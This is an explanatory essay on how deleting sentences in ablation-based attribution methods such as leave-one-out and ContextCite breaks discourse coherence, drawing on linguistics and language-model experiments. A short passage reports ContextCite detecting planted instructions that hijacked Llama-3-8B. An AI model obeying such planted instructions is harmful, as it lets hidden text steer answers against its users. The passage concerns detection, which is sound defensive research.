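# How deleting text breaks discourse coherence and distorts causal tests of what a language model relied on

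## What does deleting a sentence tell us about a model?

A deletion test, or ablation, tests which parts of an input a language model relied on. The investigator removes one part of the input, often a single sentence, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. A large change counts as evidence that the output depended on the missing part. The basic version requires no access to the model's internals beyond the probabilities it assigns. Researchers have applied it to both small text classifiers and large chatbots.

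A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes a response by choosing tokens one after another. The text it starts from usually contains more than the user's question. A chatbot may also receive web pages, company documents or the output of other software, while the user sees only the answer. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons for wanting to know which of this material affected the answer: crediting sources, cutting text that has no effect, and catching text planted to steer the model.

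Deleting a sentence tests whether a model would have given the same answer without it. If it would not have, the output relied on the sentence. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines influence in this way, saying that a set of tokens influences a model if removing them would substantially affect what it generates. Under a strict reading of that definition, a deletion test cannot be wrong, because influence is whatever deletion reveals. Most people who run the test have a narrower question, which is whether the model used the information in the sentence. The answers to these two questions can differ because the sentences of a text depend on one another. A later sentence that contains "she", "so" or "again" may need an earlier one to make sense. Linguists call these connections discourse coherence. Deleting a sentence removes its information and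 may also make the sentences around it harder to interpret, and a single score does not separate these effects.

### The leave-one-out score

The simplest procedure deletes one sentence at a time. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of sentence i as a difference of two log probabilities:

score(i) = log p(response | full text) − log p(response | text without sentence i)

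Both terms contain the same user question and the same response. The model first answers with the full text available. The investigator then computes the probability the model assigns to that exact answer when sentence i is missing. The model doesn't generate a second answer, which removes one source of noise, since a model that samples its words can answer the same prompt differently by chance.

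Suppose the answer has probability 0.60 with the full text and 0.15 without sentence i. The score is ln 0.60 − ln 0.15, or about 1.39, so the sentence made the answer four times as likely. A score near zero means the deletion made almost no difference, and a negative score means the answer became more likely without the sentence. Because the score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, a fall from 0.04 to 0.01 also gives 1.39.

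A text of n sentences needs n + 1 runs of the model, which takes a lot of computation for long documents and large models, so much recent work tries to approximate the score. Liu and colleagues store and reuse intermediate computations, score whole paragraphs before single sentences, and use a small model in place of a large one. Together these shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one. That agreement supports using the smaller model, but it is less informative about what the scores mean, since two related models could agree because they use the same sentences or because the same damaged text affects them in similar ways.

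Liaw and colleagues go further and prove that, if the model's output changes smoothly enough as parts of the input fade out, the number of runs needed to estimate every leave-one-out value depends on the acceptable error and not on the length of the text. They checked the method on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. Computation is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, and how the scores are interpreted matters more.

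### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A related pair of measures comes from work on classifiers, which assign a label to a text instead of writing an answer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the snippets, called rationales, that justify each label. An explanation method can also propose a rationale, and the two measures test whether the classifier used it. In what follows, m(x) is the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label on the input x, and r is the rationale.

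Comprehensiveness is m(x) − m(x without r), the drop in a label's probability when the rationale r is deleted from the input x. If the label "Forest" has probability 0.90 on the whole input and 0.30 without the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60.

Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r). If the rationale alone gives "Forest" a probability of 0.80, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.

High comprehensiveness suggests that the rationale influenced the prediction. For sufficiency, a low score is better because it means the snippets alone nearly restore the original confidence. Both measures subtract plain probabilities, so they can rank deletions differently from the leave-one-out score. The fall from 0.60 to 0.15 counts as 0.45, while the fall from 0.04 to 0.01 counts as 0.03.

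A positive score does not necessarily show that the deleted words were especially important, because deleting random words can also lower a classifier's confidence. DeYoung and colleagues compared the two kinds of deletion. One of their datasets, e-SNLI, consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. They deleted between 1 and 50 per cent of the words and averaged the results. The classifier, a neural network built on the language model BERT, lost 0.437 in confidence when the words were selected by LIME, an explanation method that fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour on altered inputs. It lost 0.081 when the words were selected at random. Random words carry content too, so the second figure does not isolate a reaction to broken text. The researchers described how to measure faithfulness, meaning whether a rationale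 really drove a prediction, as an open question.

Both measures may also give the classifier off-distribution inputs, meaning kinds of text that were rare or absent in its training data. Comprehensiveness uses a text with passages removed, and sufficiency uses a few snippets without their surrounding text. The classifier's output on such inputs may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary text.

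### ContextCite

Leave-one-out scoring deletes one sentence at a time from an otherwise intact text. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a different method, which has become a standard point of comparison for work on chatbot answers. The paper defines context attribution as the general task of finding the parts of the supplied text that led a model to a particular statement.

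The procedure starts with a finished response and a text split into sentences. The program keeps or deletes each sentence at random with equal probability, joins the remaining sentences, and records the probability that the model assigns to the original response given the shortened text. It repeats this with new random choices, 32 times in the version that uses the least compute. Each run produces a row of ones and zeros showing which sentences were kept, and a probability p.

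Next the program converts each p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear fit better than a probability between 0 and 1. It then fits a linear model that predicts this value as a constant plus the weights of the sentences that stayed. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and so pushes most of them to exactly zero. The nonzero weights are the attribution scores. A weight of 2 means that the sentence's presence raises the converted probability by about 2, whichever other sentences are present.

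Thirty-two runs can be enough for a text with many more sentences, provided only a few of them matter. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica using a text of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for nearly all the effect. The recorded probabilities fell into four clusters, one for each combination of those two sentences being present or absent, and deleting both had about the same effect as the two separate deletions added together. A linear model fits that case well but does worse when the text repeats information. If two sentences state the same fact and either one is enough, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, while a linear fit on coin-toss deletions gives each roughly half the effect of losing both. With five copies, each gets only a sixteenth of the effect of losing them all. Cohen-Wang and colleagues identify repeated information as a likely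 cause of failure and advise users to set aside a few deletions to test the fit.

*Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to long conversations with AI agents, using 64 deletion runs for a median of 77 sentences. The fit therefore had more unknowns than observations and returned only a few non-zero weights. Tracing backwards one step at a time, from a statement to its sources and then to their sources, raised the share of correct sources found with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 41.6 to 85.7 per cent. A single pass misses these chains of sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had earlier described a short chain in which a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The second statement follows from the first, so deleting the birth date from the source text may not change it.

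In published evaluations, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat rankings based on attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. The tests used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three question-answering and summarisation datasets. However, both evaluation metrics also rely on deletion. One measures how far the response's log probability falls when the top-ranked sentences are removed, and the other measures how well the scores predict the effects of new random deletions. Good results on these metrics show that the scores predict what deletion does, but not whether those effects reflect the model's use of the deleted content.

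Better evidence comes from cases with a known cause. In documents where a planted instruction had hijacked Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 cases. This is close to the best result a deletion test could get, but planted instructions are easy cases for deletion. The sentences around a planted instruction seldom refer back to it, so removing it leaves them much as they were.

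### Causing a statement and supporting it

A sentence can cause a model's statement without supporting it, or the reverse. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the terms "contributive" for sources that cause an output and "corroborative" for sources that support it. It defined contributive sources in terms of training data, by comparing a model with one trained without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended the distinction to text in the prompt.

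If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, a deletion test can find the misread sentence, but a search for support can't, because no sentence supports the claim. The opposite happens when the supplied text states a fact that the model had already learned in training. The sentence supports the answer, but the model gives the same answer without it, so the sentence's deletion score is close to zero.

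A low score can therefore mean either that the sentence is irrelevant or that it repeats what the model already has in its weights, as Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) argue in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They ranked text segments by importance, trained the model further on the same knowledge, and ranked the segments again. On Llama 3 8B, the rankings before and after this training agreed only moderately for four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, with overlap scores between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings.

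Trinh and colleagues count this instability as a failure of the methods because they want a score for whether the knowledge in a segment contributes, wherever the model gets it from. It is less clearly a failure if the question is only whether the model relied on the segment itself. A model that has since learned a fact may depend less on the sentence that states it, in which case the score should change. An engineer can use deletion to try to find out why a model produced an answer, but a reader can't use it to check whether the sources support that answer.

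### When the other sentences change too

All of these scores assume that deleting a sentence doesn't change what the others mean. In an appendix on the limits of their method, Cohen-Wang and colleagues show how this assumption can fail. Their example has three sentences: John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "He sometimes visits San Francisco." "He" refers to Charlie in the full text, but to John once the sentence about Charlie is deleted. The deletion was meant to remove one fact about Charlie, but it also adds a claim that John sometimes visits San Francisco. They suggest that other kinds of ablation might remove information more cleanly, but they don't measure how often such shifts in meaning occur or how much they affect the scores.

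The question is more pressing for ContextCite than for leave-one-out because ContextCite keeps or deletes each sentence with equal probability, so a typical test text lacks about half of its sentences. If one sentence depends on another, it remains without the other in a quarter of the runs, on average. For most datasets, the program joins the remaining sentences together. For HotpotQA, it also keeps a document's title if at least one of the document's sentences remains, which may give a pronoun a name to refer to when its antecedent has been deleted.

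Another result suggests, but does not prove, that dependencies matter. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, again with Llama-3-8B, the fitted model predicted the effects of new deletions less accurately. They propose that words may depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, which would make adding up their separate effects less accurate, or that an answer may draw on too many individual words for a sparse fit to capture.

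A short inspection record shows the same kind of shift as the example of John and Charlie:

> (1) Ruth Bell designed the pump. (2) Maria Okafor inspected it in March. (3) She found a crack in the seal. (4) So the launch was delayed. (5) In June, Anna Lind inspected the pump again.

Delete (2), and the remaining text is still fluent, but "She" now seems to be Ruth Bell.

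## What do the remaining sentences lose when one is deleted?

Deleting a sentence from the inspection record can cause other problems besides the switch from Maria Okafor to Ruth Bell. Sentence (3) gives the cause of the delay in (4), and "again" in (5) presupposes an earlier inspection. Linguists study these links as anaphora, coherence relations and presupposition. When a deletion breaks one of them, the reader may notice a gap, but often something else in the text fills it and the reader continues with a different meaning.

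### Reference

An anaphor is an expression that gets its meaning from an earlier one, its antecedent. Pronouns are the most familiar anaphors, but phrases with "the" or "this" can work the same way. "The pump" in (5) refers to the pump in (1). No sentence before (3) mentions a seal, but the reader knows that pumps have seals and assumes that "the seal" in (3) belongs to the pump under inspection. Linguists call this inference bridging.

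Deleting both (1) and (2) makes the record open with "She found a crack in the seal". The gap is obvious because "She" has no antecedent and the seal could belong to anything. Deleting only (2) leaves "She" with the wrong antecedent.

Centering theory helps to explain why the wrong reading comes so easily. Grosz, Joshi and Weinstein (1995), in *Centering*, set out to explain why some sequences of sentences are easier to follow than others that carry the same information. In their theory each sentence Uₙ has a set of forward-looking centers, Cf(Uₙ). These are the people and things it brings up, ranked by prominence. Grammatical role does much to settle the ranking, with the subject first, then objects, then everything else. Every sentence except the first in its stretch of text also has exactly one backward-looking center, Cb, which connects it to the sentence before:

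Cb(Uₙ₊₁) = the highest-ranked member of Cf(Uₙ) that comes up again in Uₙ₊₁

Under the first rule, a sentence that uses a pronoun for anything carried over from the previous sentence must also use one for its backward-looking center. Under the second, which is a preference, texts read best when they stay with the same center, less well when they keep it but move it out of the most prominent position, and worst when they keep switching to a new one.

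In the full record, Maria Okafor is the subject of (2), so she ranks highest there and is the natural referent for "She" in (3). Without (2), sentence (3) directly follows (1), whose subject is Ruth Bell, so Ruth Bell ranks highest and becomes the natural referent instead. The step from (1) to (3) obeys both rules. By the theory's standard it is smoother than the original, because the backward-looking center in the full record shifts from the pump ("it") in (2) to Maria Okafor in (3), and the shortened record has no such shift. Checking the text for awkward transitions would therefore not catch the error.

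Readers notice a wrong antecedent only if the rest of the sentence clashes with it. Grosz and colleagues give an example in which Terry phones Tony at six in the morning to invite him sailing. The next sentence is "He was sick and furious at being woken up so early." Readers first take "He" to be Terry, the center of the story so far, then switch to Tony when they reach "sick". The pump record has no such clash, because either a designer or an inspector could easily find a crack. If (3) had been "She had never seen the design before", deleting (2) would have left an obvious contradiction.

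Deleting a sentence can do damage even when the antecedent survives. In another example from Grosz and colleagues, John has been acting oddly and calls up Mike. Mike is studying for his driver's test. The next sentence is "He was annoyed by John's call." Without the sentence about the test, Mike is still in the text, but the story is still about John. The last sentence then uses a pronoun for Mike and a name for John, which breaks the rule about pronouns. Grosz and colleagues judged the shortened version unacceptable unless there is a second man called John, but added in a footnote that reading experiments by Gordon, Grosz and Gilliom (1993) suggest this judgment was too strong.

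Deleting text can also change what a definite phrase refers to. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, argued that "the cat" means the cat that is most salient at that point in the conversation. In his example, Bruce is in a carton in the room, and another cat, Albert, lives with friends in New Zealand. "The cat" means Bruce at first, but after a few remarks about Albert it means Albert. The example ends by saying that "he" will stay "there", because Miriam would be sad if "the cat" went away. Without the remarks about New Zealand, the ending still reads well, but "he" and "the cat" now refer to Bruce, and "there" refers to the carton.

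All these examples involve neighbouring sentences. Centering theory covers transitions between them only within a discourse segment, a stretch of text with a single purpose. Walker, in *Centering, Anaphora Resolution, and Discourse Structure*, objected to this limit because writers often use an ordinary pronoun to carry a center across a segment boundary. A deletion at the end of one paragraph can therefore change the meaning of a sentence in the next, and an investigator who checks only the sentence after the cut may miss the change.

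### Coherence relations

Readers also look for a reason why one sentence follows another. Linguists call this reason a coherence relation. *Pronoun interpretation in Mandarin Chinese follows principles of Bayesian inference* illustrates two with the same opening, "John impressed Bill." If the next sentence is "He was a fabulous young man", the reader takes it as an explanation of why Bill was impressed, and "he" is John. If it is "He decided to hire this fabulous young man", the reader takes it as a result, and "he" is Bill.

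Hobbs (1979), in *Coherence and coreference*, defined such relations by the inferences that a reader can draw from successive parts of a text. He noticed that a passage often makes sense if two noun phrases refer to the same thing, and that readers then assume they do. His observation fits the record without (2), which makes sense if "She" is Ruth Bell, so the reader has no reason to look for anyone else. Kehler (2002), in *Coherence, Reference, and the Theory of Grammar*, sorted the relations into three families taken from the philosopher David Hume: resemblance (sentences that describe similar or contrasting things), cause or effect, and contiguity (sentences that describe events that follow one another). He argued that the type of relation affects how readers interpret pronouns, along with several other features of grammar.

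Connectives can also determine who a pronoun refers to. In "Al frightened Bart because he drank all the wine", an example from *Pronoun Resolution in Turkish* (2026), "he" refers to Al, but if "so" replaces "because", it refers to Bart. A deletion that changes how two sentences relate can therefore change a pronoun's referent, even if the names on either side stay the same.

The clearest case in the pump record is the deletion of (3), the sentence about the crack:

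> Ruth Bell designed the pump. Maria Okafor inspected it in March. So the launch was delayed. In June, Anna Lind inspected the pump again.

"So" still introduces a result, but the only nearby cause is now the inspection. A reader would conclude that inspecting the pump held up the launch, perhaps because it took too long, a claim that isn't in the original. This kind of error is possible because connectives indicate a relation without specifying what it connects, and some don't even specify the relation. *Form and function* points out that "and" can join two facts, two successive events, a cause and its effect, or two contrasting statements, and the reader has to work out which from the content of the sentences. "So" is more specific, but the reader still has to find the cause in the preceding text.

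#### Nucleus and satellite

Rhetorical structure theory (RST), a theory of coherence relations, also makes a prediction about deletion. RST grew out of work in the 1980s on programs that write text, and *Rhetorical Structure Theory* (Mann and Thompson, 1988) gave it new definitions. Its most common pattern links a nucleus, the span of text that matters more to the writer's purpose, to a satellite, the span that supports it. When a claim is followed by evidence, the claim is the nucleus and the evidence is the satellite. Some relations, such as contrast and sequence, have several nuclei of equal weight.

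According to the theory, a text that loses its satellites should still read like a summary of the original, while one that loses its nuclei should become incoherent because the supporting material has nothing left to support. If this held for single deletions, an investigator could safely delete satellites and treat scores for nuclei with more caution.

An example from the RST site's *Introduction to RST* shows both the appeal of the idea and a problem with it. A magazine abstract titled "Darwin as a Geologist" opens with the concession that people now tend to see him as a biologist. It then gives three pieces of evidence for the title: geology was his main work on the *Beagle*, he saw himself as a geologist, and "His work contributed significantly to the field." Removing the title, which belongs to the nucleus, leaves the abstract opening with a "He" that has no antecedent. Removing the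 last sentence, a satellite, leaves the rest unaffected. Both results fit the prediction. But if the first two pieces of evidence are removed and the third is kept, "the field" follows a statement about biology, and a reader could easily take biology to be the field.

The prediction covers removing all the satellites, but a deletion test often removes one and leaves others that depend on it. A satellite can also contain the antecedent or cause that another sentence needs. RST allows two analyses of (3) and (4) in the pump record. The crack is a satellite giving the cause if the delay is the main point, and the delay is a satellite giving the result if the crack is the main point. Under either analysis, deleting (3) leaves "So" attached to the inspection.

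It isn't always clear which sentence is the nucleus, either. The RST site describes an analysis as a trained reader's judgement of what the writer plausibly intended, and allows more than one per text. Moore and Pollack (1992) argued, in reply to the theory, that a text needs an analysis of how the facts relate and an analysis of what the writer is trying to achieve, both at the same time. The prediction is best treated as a rough guide to how much of the message survives a cut, and it doesn't guarantee that the remaining sentences keep their meanings.

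### Presupposition

A presupposition is something a writer or speaker takes for granted in a sentence. Certain words, which linguists call triggers, introduce presuppositions. "Again" presupposes that something happened before, and "too" that something similar is true of someone or something else. Definite phrases are also triggers, as in "The king of France is bald," which presupposes that France has a king.

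Lewis observed that a sentence seldom fails when its presupposition is missing. If you tell a stranger that all Fred's children are asleep, the stranger will assume that Fred has children. Lewis called this accommodation. His rule is that if someone says something that requires a presupposition P, and nobody has been taking P for granted, then people start taking P for granted at that moment, other things being equal and within certain limits.

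Readers of the intact pump record already have to accommodate a presupposition. Sentence (4) refers to "the launch" although no earlier sentence has mentioned a launch, and readers accept it without trouble. An unmet presupposition therefore doesn't show that someone has cut the text.

Deleting (2) also removes the March inspection that "again" in (5) refers to, so the reader has to guess what the earlier inspection was. This is easy to do. Someone who finds a crack in a seal has presumably looked at the pump, so a reader can take Ruth Bell's discovery as the first inspection. That reader then believes that Ruth Bell inspected her own pump, which neither version states. Another reader might decide that Anna Lind had inspected it once before.

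Lewis notes that accommodation works in conversation only if nobody objects, for example by pointing out that France has three kings. Readers of a document can't ask the writer anything, but they still don't accept every presupposition. Kissine and Pantazi (2017), in *Pragmatic accommodation*, describe accommodation as something listeners do to keep up with a conversation, and say it is hard to predict which presuppositions listeners will accept. An investigator can search a text for "again" and "too", but the search won't show whether a deletion leaves a noticeable gap or one that readers fill without thinking.

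A partial match elsewhere in the text can make a missing event harder to notice. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Dutch reading experiments by Schmitz and colleagues (2025) and Kloostra and colleagues (2026). In one story, a manager eats a pear and an assistant eats an apple. Later the manager "again" eats an apple, which makes no sense because the manager hasn't eaten one before. Eye-tracking showed that people read the word "apple" more easily when somebody in the story had eaten an apple than when nobody had. In one experiment they also rated such stories as more acceptable. The researchers call this a coherence illusion, and Takmaz and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. The stories weren't made by deleting sentences, so the experiments don't show how often a gap left by a deletion is hidden in this way. In the pump record, a sentence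 about the inspection of another pump might hide such a gap.

### How common is the damage?

An extractive summariser shortens a document by copying out a few sentences and dropping the rest, so its summaries are evidence of what happens to the remaining sentences after a large deletion. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) studied 1,600 such summaries, one from each of 16 systems for each of 100 English news articles chosen at random from a standard test set. The summaries kept the sentences in their original order.

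Four people with training in language processing, including two of the study's authors, spent about three months checking the results. Two of the four read each summary separately alongside the full article, then settled their differences over reference and linking words. Judging whether a summary was misleading in some other way is more subjective, so the study counted it as misleading only if both readers said so. They found at least one error in 484 summaries (30.3 per cent), and some had more than one.

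| Type of error | What goes wrong | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coreference | A pronoun or definite phrase has no clear antecedent | 15.4% |
| Incorrect coreference | A pronoun or definite phrase refers to something different from what it meant in the article | 3.9% |
| Incomplete discourse | A linking word such as "but", or a fragment of a sentence, lacks the text it needs | 10.7% |
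| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or fragment connects to the wrong text | 1.1% |
| Other misleading information | The choice of sentences gives a false impression in some other way | 4.9% |

Summaries of an article about Mount Everest show these errors. The article begins by saying that most climbers fail to reach the summit but do leave their trash, and that this is why an Indian army team plans a clean-up. One summary dropped the sentences about trash, so "That's why" followed the statement that most climbers fail, and the failures seemed to be the reason for the expedition. "So" in the pump record becomes misleading in the same way when (3) is deleted. Another summary opened with "But they do leave their trash", and readers couldn't tell who "they" were or what "But" was contrasting. A third summary, from a system that cuts sentences into pieces, put the deaths of more than 200 climbers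 next to the words "to clean up the trash", as if they had died while collecting litter.

Visible gaps outnumbered wrong connections by about four to one for reference and more than nine to one for linking words. Silent changes of relation are probably more common than the second ratio suggests. The study counted the "That's why" error as one of reference because "that" is a pronoun, even though the error changed a cause. It also left out relations that no linking word marks, which the researchers said were rare in their data and would have been hard to label consistently.

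The errors also depended on which part of the article a system kept. The simplest system, which copied the first three sentences, made the fewest errors. Most links are to earlier sentences, so the start of an article usually makes sense without the rest, though in a few cases the third sentence needed the fourth to complete it. The two systems with the most errors picked whatever text best matched a reference summary, which gave them an unfair advantage on the usual measure of quality. One of them often took sentences from the middle of an article, where pronouns and linking words are more likely to depend on something earlier. The other extracted pieces of sentences and produced the most wrong connections of any system.

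These rates don't apply directly to a deletion test. A summary discards most of an article, so antecedents often disappear completely. Leave-one-out scoring removes a single sentence, which breaks fewer links. But it also leaves more people and events in the text that a pronoun can wrongly seem to refer to once it has lost its antecedent, so a larger share of the errors may go unnoticed. ContextCite's random deletions fall between the two, removing about half of the sentences. The sufficiency measure is closest to summarization, since it gives a classifier only a few selected snippets. The rates are also limited by coming from news, although Zhang and colleagues also looked at 23 summaries of medical papers and found seven errors of reference and two involving linking words.

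Software can find some of the silent errors. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that runs a coreference model, which groups words that refer to the same thing, on both the article and the summary. The program flags any word whose group has changed. Of the 32 cases it flagged as incorrect coreference, 28 were real, but it found fewer than half of the coreference errors that the human readers had marked.

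#### How many sentences can stand alone

Another way to estimate the risk is to count how many sentences depend on the text around them. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to rewrite sentences from English Wikipedia so that they made sense alone. Each rewrite had to be true under exactly the same conditions as the original sentence in its context, but it didn't have to preserve what the original merely implied. The annotators could make small changes, such as replacing "She" with a name, removing "therefore" or adding "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival".

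In a training set of 11,290 sentences, 31 per cent could stand alone as written, 60 per cent could after editing, and 9 per cent could not be fixed with small changes. In a development set of 1,945 sentences, the figures were 21, 67 and 12 per cent. The researchers suggest that a change to the annotation software may explain the difference. In both sets, more than two-thirds of the sentences needed context from outside the sentence. Those that small changes could not fix were often part of a story or relied heavily on the sentences just before them.

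Wikipedia sentences are also relatively easy to separate from their context. Choi and colleagues chose Wikipedia after a pilot study in which news and literary texts proved much harder. They left out plot summaries, which are often impossible to repair, and the first sentence of each page. Roughly half of the sampled sentences answered a factual question, and the other half came from random places on the same pages. The share of sentences that can stand alone is probably lower in novels and news reports.

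However, these figures measure how much a sentence depends on everything around it, including the page title. A deletion test often removes only one sentence, so the figures don't show that most deletions do damage. If a name appears five times, deleting one of the sentences that contain it may leave every pronoun with the right antecedent. Some of the edits were also optional, such as adding that Charles Darwin was an English naturalist. Crowd workers sometimes disagreed about whether a sentence could be made to stand alone. Any two of them agreed 85 per cent of the time, but since most sentences can, much of that agreement could arise by chance.

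The study also gives some idea of how sentences depend on their context. An automatic system that replaced pronouns and short names with longer, earlier versions changed 36.5 per cent of the sentences. Connectives were a smaller problem, as only 3.5 per cent of 200 sampled sentences needed a word such as "for instance" or "therefore" removed. In early trials, annotators needed the whole document for 10 to 20 per cent of the sentences, which supports Walker's point that links can reach well beyond the neighbouring sentence.

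### Harmless, visible and silent deletions

Deleting a sentence doesn't harm the others if none of them depends on it, or if the text provides the same antecedent, cause or event elsewhere. Sentence (5) is safe to delete because it comes last and no earlier sentence sets it up. Sentence (4) is also safe, because "In June, Anna Lind inspected the pump again" means the same whether or not the reader knows about the delay. But the last sentence of a text isn't always safe to delete. If (4) had been "The launch was delayed for two reasons" and (5) had given those reasons, deleting (5) would have left (4) incomplete.

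The damage is visible when a sentence depends on deleted text and nothing in the remaining text can replace it. Without (1), the record opens with "Maria Okafor inspected it in March." Readers immediately notice that something is missing, but they lose little of the meaning because "the pump" in (5) later identifies "it". Without (1), (2) and (3), the record begins "So the launch was delayed", with no cause given.

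If the remaining text offers a substitute for what was deleted, it stays fluent but changes its meaning. This happens when either (2) or (3) is missing. Larger deletions can produce stranger results. Without both (2) and (3), the record reads "Ruth Bell designed the pump. So the launch was delayed", which makes her design seem to be the cause of the delay. Repeating the names and causes in the remaining sentences would prevent these errors, and researchers can use such rewrites as an experimental control.

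How awkward a shortened text sounds is therefore a poor guide to how much its meaning has changed. An investigator who discarded the awkward records would reject the version without (1), whose meaning is mostly intact. They would keep the versions without (2) and (3), though one has the wrong person and the other has the wrong cause.

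## Do language models react to broken coherence?

The shortened pump records can mislead a human reader, but they distort a deletion test only if the language model also responds to the damage. The model may treat the remaining text as unusual and change its predictions for that reason. It may also process the text as normal and interpret "She" as Ruth Bell. Most experiments look for the first response because it appears directly in the model's probabilities.

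### Measuring the reaction

The usual measure is surprisal, the negative log probability that a model gives a word in its context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | everything before it)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits, and each additional bit halves the probability. The leave-one-out score is a difference in surprisal. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of an answer from 0.60 to 0.15, the answer's surprisal rises from 0.74 to 2.74 bits. This 2-bit rise is the same as the score of 1.39 in natural logarithms.

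Experiments on coherence mostly measure surprisal at or just after the broken link. A deletion test measures it at the answer, which may come much later. A change in surprisal at the break therefore suggests that surprisal at the answer could change too, but doesn't show by how much.

High surprisal also doesn't show what is wrong with a text. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) found that surprisal rose for ungrammatical sentences, for nonsensical sentences, and for sentences that were correct but odd. Most of the highest values came from the nonsensical sentences. Researchers try to avoid this problem by comparing texts that differ in only one respect. Measuring surprisal also requires a model's word probabilities, which the companies behind many commercial chatbots don't release. As a result, nearly all the evidence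 comes from open models much smaller than the best current ones.

### Presuppositions

Takmaz and colleagues tested ten language models, six built for Dutch and four multilingual, on a collection of stories that includes the Dutch one about the manager who "again" eats an apple. The simplest stories have a single character, such as Megan, who finds a bowl of fruit, eats one piece and leaves another. The next morning she "again" eats an apple. Each of 36 stories has four versions, and Megan's differ only in what she ate and what she left. The table gives the average surprisal, in bits, of "an apple" and the matching phrases in the other stories for two of the Dutch models.

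| Megan ate | She did not eat | Does "again" make sense? | GEITje-7B | GPT-Neo-125M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a yellow apple | a green apple | Yes | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| a yellow apple | a green pear | Yes | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| a yellow pear | a green apple | No | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| a yellow pear | a green pear | No | 17.4 | 13.3 |

In all ten models, surprisal rose in this order and was highest when Megan had eaten no apple and the story had mentioned none. Mentioning an apple that she left in the bowl (a "matching distractor") cut GEITje's surprisal by about half, although the ending still made no sense.

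Some of that drop may have little to do with "again". Niu and colleagues (2025) found that language models give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the prompt, relevant or not, and the word "apple" is new in the bottom row of the table. The two middle rows make a fairer comparison because each mentions one apple and one pear. For GEITje, with 7 billion parameters, surprisal was 3.9 bits higher for the senseless ending than for the sensible one, which makes the phrase roughly 14 times less likely. For GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, the gap was only 0.9 bits. In the stories about a manager and an assistant, the gap was 3.6 bits for GEITje and 0.1 for GPT-Neo. GPT-Neo responded mainly to whether the story had mentioned an apple, and hardly at all to who had eaten it.

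The results for "too" were weaker. The six Dutch models gave about the same surprisal to a coherent story with a mismatching distractor as to an incoherent story with a matching one. The final sentence of every story, in both the "again" and "too" sets, contained the word being tested. Without a version that left the word out, it is hard to say how much of the reaction came from the unmet presupposition and how much from a change of topic.

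We can only infer how these results apply to deletion tests. If models treat a shortened text as they treat these stories, deleting sentence (2) from the pump record might barely raise their surprisal at "again" when the record still mentions the inspection of another pump. Such breaks would be most likely to go unnoticed in maintenance logs, medical notes and other texts that describe many similar events.

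Models also accept presuppositions that nothing supports. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) asked chatbots questions that presupposed false and implausible events. One question was whether the AfD, a right-wing German party, resented that the politician Tino Chrupalla had held a language course at a rival party's conference. A Llama model answered that the party had taken it badly. A model that accepts this premise would probably also accept an inspection that the pump record no longer mentions.

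People accept some presuppositions more readily than others, and models don't reproduce these differences well. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026) compared model and human judgments of "if" sentences and found that models generally had trouble with accommodation that comes in degrees, though Qwen2.5-7B came closest. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026) suggests one reason: RoBERTa and DeBERTa relied more on where a trigger stood in the sentence than on what it meant. They still agreed with human judgments more than 90 per cent of the time when the researchers changed a sentence's structure or context. But when the researchers swapped in words that broke the link between the trigger and the presupposed statement, the models detected that the statement no longer followed in only 24 to 52 per cent of cases.

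### Pronouns

Early tests found that language models had little sensitivity to the choice between a pronoun and a noun. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen, 2021) tested the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, and DialoGPT, a related 345-million-parameter model trained further on Reddit conversations. In one example, a sentence about a man at the top of a ladder was followed by either "you can't see him yet" or "you can't see the man at the top of the ladder yet". Neither model showed a clear preference for the pronoun. The test was weak because repeating the noun is clumsy but still clear.

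A pronoun with nothing to refer to is a more serious fault, and newer models do react to it. In *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and two older GPT models. In one experiment, the first sentence said either that a farmer owned a cow or that he didn't, and the second was "It was away on the meadow." All six models tended to give the second sentence a higher probability when there was a cow for "it" to refer to. In another experiment, "He dreamed of the harvest" followed either "A farmer worked in the field" or "Every farmer worked in the field". It sounds wrong after "Every farmer". The Llama models responded in the expected way about 75 per cent of the time, while people almost always did.

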